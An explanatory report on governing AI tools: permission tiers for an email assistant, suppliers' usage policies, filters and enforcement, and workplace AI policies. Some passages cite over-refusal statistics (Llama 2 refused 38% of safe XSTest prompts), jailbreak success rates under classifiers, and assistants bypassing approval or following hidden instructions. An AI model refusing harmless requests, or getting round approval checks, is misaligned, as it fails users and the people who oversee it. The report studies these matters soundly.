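An online shop lets customers return goods within 30 days. A customer asks about the deadline, and the shop's AI assistant drafts a reply that says 60 days. What happens next depends on how the shop has configured the assistant. Each setting in the table needs its own controls and those of the settings above it.

| Setting | What the assistant can change | What a person still has to do | What governance must add |
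|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts in a window | Nothing | Copy the text, address it and send it | Rules on what staff may paste in, and a check of the facts |
| Saves to the drafts folder | The contents of the mailbox | Open the draft and send it | A narrow permission, a visible label on AI drafts, and an owner for each shared mailbox |
| Sends after a click | What other people receive | Approve the message | A full preview, a block on sending without approval, and monitoring of approvals |
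| Sends by itself | What other people receive | Nothing | Limits on recipients, subjects and volume, plus a separate identity, alerts and an off switch |

When the assistant drafts text in a window, the employee has to handle the text before it goes anywhere and has the returns policy to hand. The assistant is an output-only tool here, so the shop mainly needs to control what data goes in and have someone check the output.

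An assistant that saves its replies to the drafts folder is not output-only, because it writes to the mailbox. The direct harm is small, since anyone can delete a draft. But people expect a drafts folder to contain their colleagues' writing, so an employee covering for someone on holiday may assume that a person has checked the reply and send it. A label on the draft would prevent that misunderstanding.

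The technical permission also needs checking, because some mail systems may combine permission to create drafts with permission to send them. If the shop's system does, the assistant can already send email, and only its instructions are stopping it.

IMDA counts sending a communication as an irreversible action that should need human approval, and advises keeping approval requests short and clear. When an assistant sends an email after a user's click, though, the user has to see the recipient, the attachments and the complete text before clicking, because a mistake or a hidden instruction could have altered any of them. The software that sends the mail should block any message the user hasn't approved, so that the assistant can't bypass the check. Each approval should cover only the exact message shown, so that any later edit needs fresh approval.

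If the shop counts the click as a review, this setting looks safer than it is, because a bad reply takes no more effort to send than a good one. In the window, the employee has to do some work to send a bad reply.

**Sending by itself.** Nobody sees the wrong deadline before the customer does. If the assistant repeats the mistake, the damage grows with time:

wrong messages = wrong messages sent per day × days until someone notices

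If 300 customers a day ask about returns and the shop notices the error after three days, it has promised 900 customers an extra month. A limit of 50 automatic replies a day would have kept that number to 150. Volume limits and quick detection therefore matter even when the assistant is usually right.

The shop can also restrict which messages go out without approval. IMDA describes how the software company Dayos set similar limits for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

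An email to a customer would not qualify for full automation by Dayos's standard, because the shop cannot unsend it. Many companies will accept that risk when the email answers a question about opening hours, but the risk is harder to justify when the email makes a promise about refunds.

A fixed rule that sends every draft at five o'clock would expose customers to the same unchecked replies.

### When to classify a system again

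IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review. It lists technical changes, changes in the environment or the business, falling performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a light review for small changes to an agent's instructions and a full review for new models or greater autonomy. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment.

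For a tool that an organisation approved as output-only, the events worth watching for are more specific:

- The system gains permission to write, send, delete or pay anywhere.
- It gains access to confidential material, or to outside text that a stranger could have written.
- Another program begins to use its output before a person has read it.
- Someone removes an approval step, makes an approval permanent or starts approving items in batches.
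- Approval times fall well below the time it takes to read the material.
- The supplier replaces the model or announces features that act.
- The organisation offers an internal tool to customers.

The last event doesn't change the system's permissions, but it belongs on the list because customers, unlike staff, may have no way to check an answer.

IT will probably see a new permission, and purchasing may hear about a new feature. A script that reads the tool's output, or a habit of approving in batches, may be visible only to the team that uses the tool. A yearly review by a central office would catch such changes late, so someone in each team has to be responsible for reporting them.

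### Two regimes or one scale?

One argument for separate rules is clarity. An employee can easily remember that approved chatbots are fine for drafting and that anything able to send or change things needs permission from IT. Separate rules also avoid controls that would be pointless for simple tools, such as tests of whether they call the right functions. And they let specialists in agent security focus on problems specific to agents, as NIST's recent projects do.

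It is hard to set the boundary between a tool and an agent. An email assistant stops being output-only when it saves its first draft, but the danger rises far more when it starts to send emails without approval. If saving a draft were enough to make it an agent, it would fall under the same rules as an agent that makes payments. A looser boundary would let it gain permissions without a review. Suppliers would also have a reason to call their products assistants if the word "agent" brought extra obligations.

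A single scale handles gradual change better because each new permission moves the system up a step and adds the controls for that step. MSD already uses such a scale, with five levels of agency. Systems at low levels go through a light process, and MSD is building automatic enforcement of its policies before it allows the highest levels. The accounts from MSD and Dayos include no figures on mistakes or harm, so they show that companies can run such a scale, but not that it prevents more accidents than a two-part rule.

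However, a scale based on permissions alone would understate some risks. An image generator that can't change anything would rank lowest, even though people can use it to make abusive pictures. The hospital's public chatbot would too, even though patients would struggle to notice its mistakes. The OCC avoids this problem by considering consequences and human oversight as well as the transfer of agency.

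It would be better to rate tools on a single scale of permissions and judge the consequences of their outputs separately. Permissions would determine the controls on action, such as identities, spending limits and approvals. The consequences of a wrong or harmful output would determine how much testing and review the content needs, even for a tool with no permissions. Rules about content would apply at every level of permission, as the EU's transparency rules for AI-generated content do. An organisation could still tell its staff that chatbots are for drafting and agents need approval, as long as whoever maintains the list of approved chatbots checks what each one can now do.

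## What do the suppliers of these tools control?

The supplier of an output-only tool is the first company that can stop it from producing harmful content, and may be the only one when someone uses a chatbot at home.

### The path of a single request

Someone could ask a chatbot which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but a few might want to cause harm.

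Suppliers can first intervene when someone opens an account, by turning away people who are too young or live in certain countries. They have begun to check ages more actively. In January 2026 OpenAI started estimating from people's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18, so that it can give minors a more restricted version. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports a similar change to Anthropic's privacy terms from July.

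Users also have to follow the supplier's usage policy. The supplier can later close the account of someone who breaks the policy, but the policy does not block anything by itself.

The request then goes to the model, which the supplier has trained to refuse some requests and answer others only in part. A good partial answer to the cleaning question would name the combinations to avoid and explain what to do after an accident, but leave out anything that helps someone produce more gas.

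Separate programs called classifiers screen the text for prohibited material. One may block a request before it reaches the model, and another may block the answer before it reaches the user. Business customers can sometimes adjust these filters. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), developers could lower the safety settings only if their use required it, and Google could review the result. Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer does not in itself mean they have broken a rule.

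The supplier can also look for signs of misuse after the conversation. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes using automated systems and human reviewers for this. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict the accounts of repeat violators, and lets people appeal. Anthropic may warn users, slow down their access, or suspend or close their accounts. A single question about cleaning products is unlikely to lead to any of these measures, but a long series of questions about poisoning someone might.

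### Three usage policies compared

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, encouragement of self-harm, support for violent extremism, fraud, malicious hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. They differ more on adult content, politics and human review. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

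| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of current version | In force since 20 November 2026 | In force since 12 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| Sexual content | Bans sexual violence, non-consensual content and anything sexual involving minors, but has no general ban on adult content | Bans all sexually explicit content | Bans pornographic content, with possible exceptions for education, documentary, science or art |
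| Politics | Bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Bans deception, fake personas and voter suppression | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes made in order to deceive |
| Human review | A licensed professional for some advice tools, and a person for high-stakes actions | A qualified person for advice and decisions in 11 areas | Human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights |
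| Agents | No separate section | A short guideline, plus detailed rules for physical equipment | No separate section |

Suppliers' usage policies mainly target deliberate misuse, so users have to catch most ordinary errors themselves. For example, a supplier is unlikely to close the account of an employee who unknowingly circulates a sales figure that the tool made up.

Anthropic has recently tightened its rules on deception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but it gathered the scattered rules into one section, which also bans planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on. However, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026)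 reports that the company also dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. A campaign may therefore be able to use Claude to write honest letters tailored to individual voters, but OpenAI's ban on campaigning would rule out ChatGPT.

OpenAI and Google have no separate rules for agents, although OpenAI has adapted its policy's wording to them. An earlier version, archived by ConductAtlas, prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review. The current version refers to "high-stakes actions" and includes transactions and submissions. Anthropic makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through connected tools and browsers. For equipment that could injure people, Anthropic also requires a qualified person who can stop the machine, and safety limits that do not depend on the model's output.

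### When a professional has to review the answer

OpenAI prohibits building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Its October 2025 wording, which Practice Source quotes, referred to giving such advice in general. The new wording makes it clearer that the rule applies to a company selling a legal advice chatbot, which needs a lawyer, and not to a person asking ChatGPT about their own lease. OpenAI also requires human review of high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, insurance and migration, but neither OpenAI nor Google requires the reviewer to have a particular qualification.

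Anthropic's rule is the most detailed. A qualified person with the authority to change a high-risk recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone relies on it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. The rule covers 11 areas, including medicine, law, credit, hiring and public benefits. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to outputs shown to consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. The new version applies to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation.

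If the hospital's two tools ran on Claude, the record summariser would probably be exempt from the rule, because Anthropic excludes internal summaries that are not themselves the final recommendation. The public chatbot could explain in general terms why some blood tests require fasting. But if a patient with diabetes asked whether to skip a dose of insulin on the morning of a test, the answer would be a recommendation about that patient's treatment. A qualified person would have to review it first, which is impossible if the chatbot replies instantly, so the hospital would have to make the chatbot decline and pass the question to a nurse.

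Anthropic does not require a review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual. Where the law allows, an insurer may pay a claim on Claude's recommendation without a review, but it needs one before paying a reduced amount. This exception makes sense if the aim is to protect the customer, since the insurer bears the cost of a mistaken payment.

All these rules are hard to enforce. A supplier may be able to see that a company is asking its model for diagnoses, but not whether a doctor reads them before the patients do.

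### Judging the answer as well as the question

Early safety training mostly taught models to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. That works badly for the question about cleaning products. If the wording sounds innocent, the model may give every detail, and if it sounds suspicious, the model may refuse to help a worried parent.

OpenAI researchers described an alternative in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). During training, a grader scores each answer for helpfulness and for safety, which includes what the answer would enable someone to do. The model's reward is the product of the two scores:

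reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the grader multiplies them to get the reward. A detailed recipe for poisonous gas might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A partial answer that explains how to avoid an accident might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. Training would therefore favour the partial answer. If the grader added the scores instead, the recipe would get 1 and the refusal 1.1, so a useful but dangerous answer could get almost as much reward as a refusal.

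OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it had trained this way, with its earlier model o3. It also trained two otherwise similar models to isolate the effect of the method. In August 2025 it reported that the new training made models more helpful, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. It also reported that the mistakes the models still made were less severe.

The method still doesn't verify who is asking. The same description of a software flaw may be dangerous if given to a stranger but necessary for the engineer who has to fix it. Suppliers have since begun to vary their safeguards by user. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences and adjusts its filters for approved users, while OpenAI grants specific partners exceptions to some of its rules. This helps experts whose work the filters would otherwise block, but safety then also depends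 on the supplier's checks on applicants.

### Minors and people in distress

When a teenager confides in a chatbot, no adult sees the answers first. The families of several young people who died by suicide have sued suppliers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility.

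Around the time of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That is a serious weakness in a product people confide in, because the users who depend on it most may have the longest conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, and in November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

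In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. Refusing to talk to them could leave them more isolated, so OpenAI trains its models to respond supportively and point people to crisis services. On difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of an updated model's responses met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version.

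Suppliers also pass some duties on to companies that build products with their models. OpenAI prohibits using its services to expose minors to graphic content, promote unhealthy dieting to them, or engage them in sexual or violent roleplay. Anthropic sets extra rules for products serving minors and requires every public chatbot that runs on Claude to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

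California made some of these practices law with Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, such as a shop's returns assistant. A general-purpose chatbot might fall within the definition, depending on how people can use it.

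An operator of a companion chatbot must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law as signed also requires operators to report annually to the state from July 2027, including how often they referred users to crisis services.

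The rules for minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age, so a supplier that never asks has fewer duties than one that checks. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, avoids this problem by requiring the three-hour reminder for all users. But a reminder is a modest safeguard for someone in crisis, who may already know that the chatbot is not human.

### What enforcement reports show

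Suppliers publicly report some of the misuse they find. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

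The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, the first campaigns it has described as high-impact.

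ChatGPT needed no power to act in either campaign. People published the articles, circulated the forgeries and dealt with the editors.

A supplier can see the drafts and internal reports that people write with its tool, while a newspaper or social network sees only what they publish. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operatives also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped link earlier campaigns to Russia.

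However, a supplier sees only the part of an operation that uses its own tool. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary, *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, says the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and an index. OpenAI's account gives the tool a smaller role, because its models produced neither the articles nor the country reports.

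These reports can't show how many operations OpenAI missed, because OpenAI can count only those it found. They also don't show that its bans come early. The first article in the Iranian campaign dates from July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's report. Both groups had reached ChatGPT from countries where OpenAI does not offer it, or had disguised their location to do so.

It is also unclear how much a ban sets an operation back. OpenAI observed that the two October campaigns resembled complex operations from before generative AI, except that some of the work was easier. Banned operators can also move to another supplier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to a group OpenAI had already banned in 2024. OpenAI could make the connection because suppliers shared information, but its earlier ban had not stopped the group.

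### False alarms and missed misuse

Stricter safeguards tend to block more harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues measured such refusals in *XSTest* (2023), using 250 safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, completely refused 38% of them. Newer training methods aim to avoid such crude mistakes, but when misuse is rare, even a very accurate filter can block far more legitimate users than malicious ones.

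Some forms of misuse are very rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double the estimate. The figure also leaves out any violations the analysis missed.

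Filters can be much more accurate than Llama 2's refusals were. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters on attempts to extract dangerous information. The filters cut the success rate of those attempts from 86% to 4.4% and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

Suppose a filter with that accuracy screened a million conversations for violations as rare as the election ones. About 20 conversations would break the rules, and the filter would catch 19. It would also block about 3,800 harmless ones, so only one block in 200 would be correct. That error rate may be acceptable when the filter protects against a biological weapon, but it would make the filter a poor basis for closing accounts.

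Suppliers make fewer false accusations when they look for a pattern of behaviour. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page describes automated scanning of developers' traffic, with manual checks when a project repeatedly looks suspicious. But a pattern takes time to appear, and someone who needs only one harmful answer may get it before the supplier notices. Suppliers therefore need immediate filters for the most dangerous subjects and can rely more on later monitoring for spam or fake reviews.

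### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards depend on the supplier running the model on its own computers. Some suppliers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. These suppliers can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests and set rules of use in a licence, but they cannot require an account, read the conversations or ban anyone. People who download the model can also remove any filters that come with it.

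People who download a model can retrain it, which may weaken its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards on downloadable models are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall these models after release. If a supplier discovers a dangerous weakness in a hosted model, it can change the filter the same day. If the model is downloadable, the supplier can publish a corrected version, but the old one remains in use.

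Controls on hosted tools may therefore push some misuse towards models that nobody monitors. In its 2025 report, OpenAI described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware. They also asked it to research what more they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model with downloadable weights. OpenAI has also tightened its ban on using its outputs to train competing models, partly because this can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI's business, and the company can enforce it only against people it can identify.

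Downloadable models are useful, especially to organisations that do not want to send confidential material to a supplier. A hospital could run one on its own servers so that patients' records never leave the building. But the hospital would have to do much of the supplier's work, including choosing and testing filters, watching for misuse and deciding who may have an account.

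## What do workplace policies allow and forbid?

Suppliers' rules are mostly about deliberate misuse. They don't cover whether an employee may put a customer list into a chatbot, or whether someone has to check the draft it produces. Employers have to settle these questions in their own workplace policies.

Iowa's state government has a short, public policy on generative AI. The Iowa Department of Management's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025 as an interim measure. The 2026 version, published on 14 January, has the same rules but is no longer labelled interim. The rules bind employees and contractors of the agencies that the department supports.

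### The parts of a usable policy

| Part | What staff need to know | Iowa's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Which products and accounts they may use | No free tools without the department's written approval, and no personal accounts |
| Tasks | What they may use AI for | Covers drafting, code, research, summaries and decisions; forbids deception, impersonation, discrimination and breaches of privacy or copyright |
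| Data | What they may type, upload or record | No sensitive or protected data without written authorisation |
| Checks | Who reviews an output, and for what | The user checks that it is accurate, relevant and suitable, and may not use it word for word |
| Disclosure | When to tell others that AI helped | Comments mark where AI-written code starts and stops; no general rule for text |
| Responsibility | Who answers for the result, and who maintains the rules | Agencies and their staff are accountable; a "Cyber Policy Analyst" owns the document |
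| Exceptions | How to ask for something the rules forbid | A waiver from the state's chief information officer |

Iowa's policy covers all seven parts, but some of them would leave an employee unsure what is allowed. For example, it doesn't list any approved tools. The State of Oregon lists three Microsoft products for widespread use and requires separate approval for anything else. Lowe (2026), a Canadian employment lawyer, recommends in *AI is already in your workplace. Do you have a policy?* that employers put the list in an appendix, so they can change it without amending the policy. Lowe also wants each approval to specify a task, because permission to write marketing copy with a tool shouldn't extend to uploading medical records.

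The data rule is hard to follow. Iowa explains "sensitive" data only as "internal communications", so an employee may use AI to draft an email but needs written authorisation before pasting in the colleague's message that the email answers. Ranking data by sensitivity would help. The questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, gives the example of public, internal, confidential and strictly confidential documents. An employer could allow the first two classes in any approved tool, restrict the third to certain tools and ban the fourth from all of them.

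Iowa's ban on using outputs word for word is meant to make people read them, but changing one word satisfies it. It also forces employees to alter sentences that need no changes. Lowe's alternative is to match the level of review to the risk. Staff would review their own routine internal work, while anything high-risk or external would need fact-checking, verified citations and approval from someone qualified.

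Someone also has to keep the policy up to date. Illingworth (2026) admits in *How to Write an AI Policy Worth Having* that a journal policy he helped write in 2023 promised "periodic review" without a date, and that no review has happened. He now recommends a review at least every six months, with a named person responsible. Iowa set a review date of 31 March 2026 but made a position, rather than a named person, responsible.

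### One request under Iowa's rules

Suppose an employee of an Iowa agency wants an AI tool to take notes at her team's weekly meeting. She has a free app on her phone under her own account, but she can't use it. The policy forbids using personal accounts for work, and even with a work account, a free tool would need the department's written approval.

She asks her agency to buy a business version for $6,000 a year. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Approval process for participating agencies* (2025) requires advance approval for technology purchases that cost at least $25,000, take at least 750 staff hours, or raise substantial security concerns or significant compatibility concerns. The price is well below $25,000, but recordings of internal meetings probably raise security concerns. The AI policy also requires agencies to consult the department when they buy an AI tool. The state can attach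 conditions, such as a contract term that limits what the supplier does with the recordings. If the state refuses, the agency can revise the request, drop it or ask for a waiver.

The employee also needs permission for the data. Iowa's policy mentions automated note-takers by name, so the department must authorise the recordings in writing. Her agency must also train her, using a curriculum the department has approved.

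At the first meeting, the team agrees on a deadline of 5 May. The tool's notes list it as 15 May and leave out the finance director's objection to the budget. The employee uses the recording to correct the date and adds the objection from memory. She rewords the rest because she isn't allowed to circulate it as it stands. The policy doesn't require her to tell her colleagues that a machine wrote the first draft. If she had missed the wrong date, she and the agency would have been accountable for it.

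A few months later, she wants the tool to email its notes automatically, without anyone reading them first. The tool would no longer be output-only, and she would be breaking the review rule, so the agency needs a waiver. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Information Technology Governance* (2026) requires the head of the agency to sign the request. The request must include a business case, another way to meet the rule's purpose, and an outside audit or report comparing the agency's preferred solution with what the state's technology office could provide. The chief information officer decides in writing and may grant only the narrowest exception possible.

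That procedure is reasonable for an agency that wants to depart from a statewide security standard, but far too burdensome for meeting notes. Neither the AI policy nor the purchasing rule sets a deadline for a reply, so an employee who needs notes this week may be tempted to go back to the app on her phone.

The supplier could also add automatic emailing in an update without being asked. Iowa requires fresh approval only after a "material modification" to the purchase or when the technology office asks for it. Unless the office asks, the agency would have to recognise that the new feature was a material modification.

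### Bans, conditions and open permission

Iowa allows AI under certain conditions. An employer could instead ban it, or let staff use any AI tools they like and judge only the results. Open-source software projects have tried all three approaches in public. Anyone can propose a change to these projects' code, and experienced members called maintainers review the proposals before accepting them.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, compared 67 open-source projects' rules on AI-generated contributions as of February 2026. They started with the 800 most popular code repositories on a public ranking, removed those that weren't software, and found 37 with explicit rules. Links from those led to another 30. Because every project in the sample has such rules, the results can't show how common each approach is across open source.

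Fourteen projects mainly ban AI-generated contributions. QEMU, which makes software that imitates computer hardware, declines them because the copyright and licence status of generated code is unsettled. The NetBSD operating system project presumes such code is "tainted" unless its core team approves it in writing beforehand.

Forty projects allow AI under certain conditions. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, accept it only in an assisting role and require contributors to disclose its use. CloudNativePG, a database project, requires a human contributor to take full responsibility.

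The remaining 13 apply the same standards to all code, however the contributor produced it. This approach is the closest to open permission, but it still sets limits. For example, the data-transfer tool curl has the same licensing and quality rules for code written with or without AI, and its maintainers immediately ban anyone who submits a made-up security report.

Apart from copyright, most of the reasons projects give concern maintainers' time. AI greatly reduces the work of writing a proposal but not the work of checking it. Maintainers of the security tool Metasploit described submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". When a senior member of the Node.js project submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code, more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. Projects also complain of wordy descriptions that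 add nothing, bug reports that lack necessary details, rewards that attract reports of invented security flaws, and website features that encourage people to generate such material.

Yang and colleagues identify 12 strategies, each with a drawback.

| Strategy | Example | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude AI-generated work | QEMU declines it | Fewer people can take part |
| Require disclosure | Spec Kit asks for it with every proposal | More paperwork, and possibly worse treatment for those who disclose |
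| Make contributors check the licence | mpv holds them fully responsible | Contributors have to judge legal questions |
| Hold a person accountable | CloudNativePG won't accept "The AI generated it" as an answer | A higher bar for taking part |
| Demand evidence first | Kornia wants test logs | More preparation for every proposal |
| Write instructions for AI tools | JabRef tells agents not to write whole proposals | Tools may ignore them, and someone has to maintain them |
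| Limit the scope | PyTorch wants an agreed problem first | More work at the discussion stage, and fewer casual contributions |
| Limit the queue | Jaeger caps newcomers' open proposals | Newcomers wait longer |
| Close proposals and ban people | pandas may ban repeat offenders | Depends on other rules already being in place |
| Protect security reporting | llama.cpp requires a working demonstration | Useful but incomplete warnings get lost |
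| Change the platform | Zig moved from GitHub to Codeberg | Contributors have to adapt, and the project has more to run |
| Remove rewards | curl stopped paying for reported flaws | Some honest reporters may give up |

The three approaches overlap. About 17 of the 40 conditional projects also ban some things outright, such as fully generated proposals or unverified security reports.

A ban makes most sense for the copyright problem, because even a careful reviewer can't tell from reading a passage where it came from. For overload, Yang and colleagues recommend smaller proposals, evidence from the contributor and limits on the queue. They warn that new AI rules are wasted effort where existing quality controls are enough. But they studied written rules and did not measure whether any strategy worked or how many contributors followed it.

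Unlike these projects, employers know who their staff are and can train and discipline them. But a manager usually has to read what the team sends, whereas a maintainer can close a stranger's proposal unread.

### Supportive wording, disciplinary rules

A policy's tone may be a poor guide to how people are treated under it. For *What UK university AI policies actually do*, Illingworth (2026) searched on one day in February for the AI policies of all 163 UK higher education institutions that can award degrees. He could read 96 of them. For the other 67 institutions, he found no policy, a broken or changed page, or a policy behind a login.

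Illingworth first counted words, using 34 terms associated with detection and punishment, such as "misconduct", and 43 associated with education and support, such as "critical thinking". For each policy he calculated:

framing ratio = detection terms ÷ (detection terms + education terms)

A ratio of 0 means all the matched terms were educational. The average was 0.215, and 83 of the 96 policies (86%) counted as mainly educational.

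He then closely read 19 policies, chosen for variety. He judged five to be educational, two balanced, eight mainly about detection, and four to be compliance rules written in educational language. The word count had been misleading for the 12 policies in the last two groups.

The University of Southampton's policy has a ratio of only 0.081. It opens with the hope of producing "critically digitally literate" graduates, but soon lists acceptable and unacceptable uses and warns of disciplinary action. Loughborough's policy tells students to save outputs, write an acknowledgement, describe how they used the AI and reference it. Illingworth considers this an audit trail for misconduct investigations.

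Where a policy appeared was a better guide to its focus than the words it used. Seven of the 19 policies sat mainly within rules on academic misconduct, and six of those were about detection. The seventh, Durham's, separates misconduct from "unwise or unethical" use and doesn't punish the latter as misconduct.

Illingworth did all the coding himself and didn't choose the 19 policies to be representative, so his results don't show that 63% of university policies are misleading. Some of his judgements are also debatable. Saved drafts help a university investigate students, but they also help a student answer a false accusation. One of the four policies he praises, from Canterbury Christ Church University, prohibits AI in assessed work, so a strict policy can also be well explained and respectful.

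Universities have a reason to police AI use that most employers lack, because an essay is supposed to show what the student can do. But an employer can easily repeat universities' mistake by adding a paragraph on AI to its disciplinary code and calling it guidance. Staff will pay more attention to how the first colleague who admits to using AI is treated than to that paragraph.

### Do staff follow the rules?

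Some employees don't know what the rules are, and sometimes the rules haven't been written yet. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, reports uncertainty among interviewees about whether policy allowed staff to use sensitive work information with AI tools. The study didn't establish whether a relevant policy existed. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed a manager in a national ministry who reported that 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the policies were still being written.

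Executives may be quicker to threaten discipline over AI policies than to explain them. In a survey Fortune (2026) reported in April, 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for using unapproved tools. Only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy, and 34% didn't know which tools their employer had approved.

Other employees know the rule and break it. *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI* (Lira, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28. According to The Up and Up's *Good luck banning AI*, 16% said they had used AI when specifically told not to. If that is a share of everyone surveyed, it understates how often people ignore a ban, because many respondents may never have faced one. For example, if only 40% had faced a ban, two in five of them would have disobeyed it.

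Surveys that ask broader questions report higher figures. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, which includes pasting prohibited data into an approved tool. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that 66% of office workers had used tools they thought their employer didn't permit, but that figure comes from PagerDuty, a software company.

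Some staff use unapproved tools because they have no others. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, 76% of whom used AI tools they had found themselves. Just over half said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones.

Surveys conflict on whether workers hide their AI use. In the Melbourne survey, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI, but research by the software company Atlassian found nearly 80% of knowledge workers were entirely open about it with managers and colleagues. Both figures depend on people admitting what they do, and *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's.

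Atlassian also found that people rated workers who disclosed their AI use as lazier than those who didn't mention it, though this penalty almost disappeared in companies that celebrated AI. Staff who follow a disclosure policy therefore risk their reputation, even where AI is allowed.

### Hidden use and overloaded reviewers

Lowe argues that bans are impractical and often push employees to use AI without oversight. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study, reports that some blind and low-vision software professionals secretly used AI despite their employers' bans, three of them on personal laptops. They weren't willing to lose a tool that helped them keep pace with their colleagues. A ban without exceptions can harm disabled staff more than other employees.

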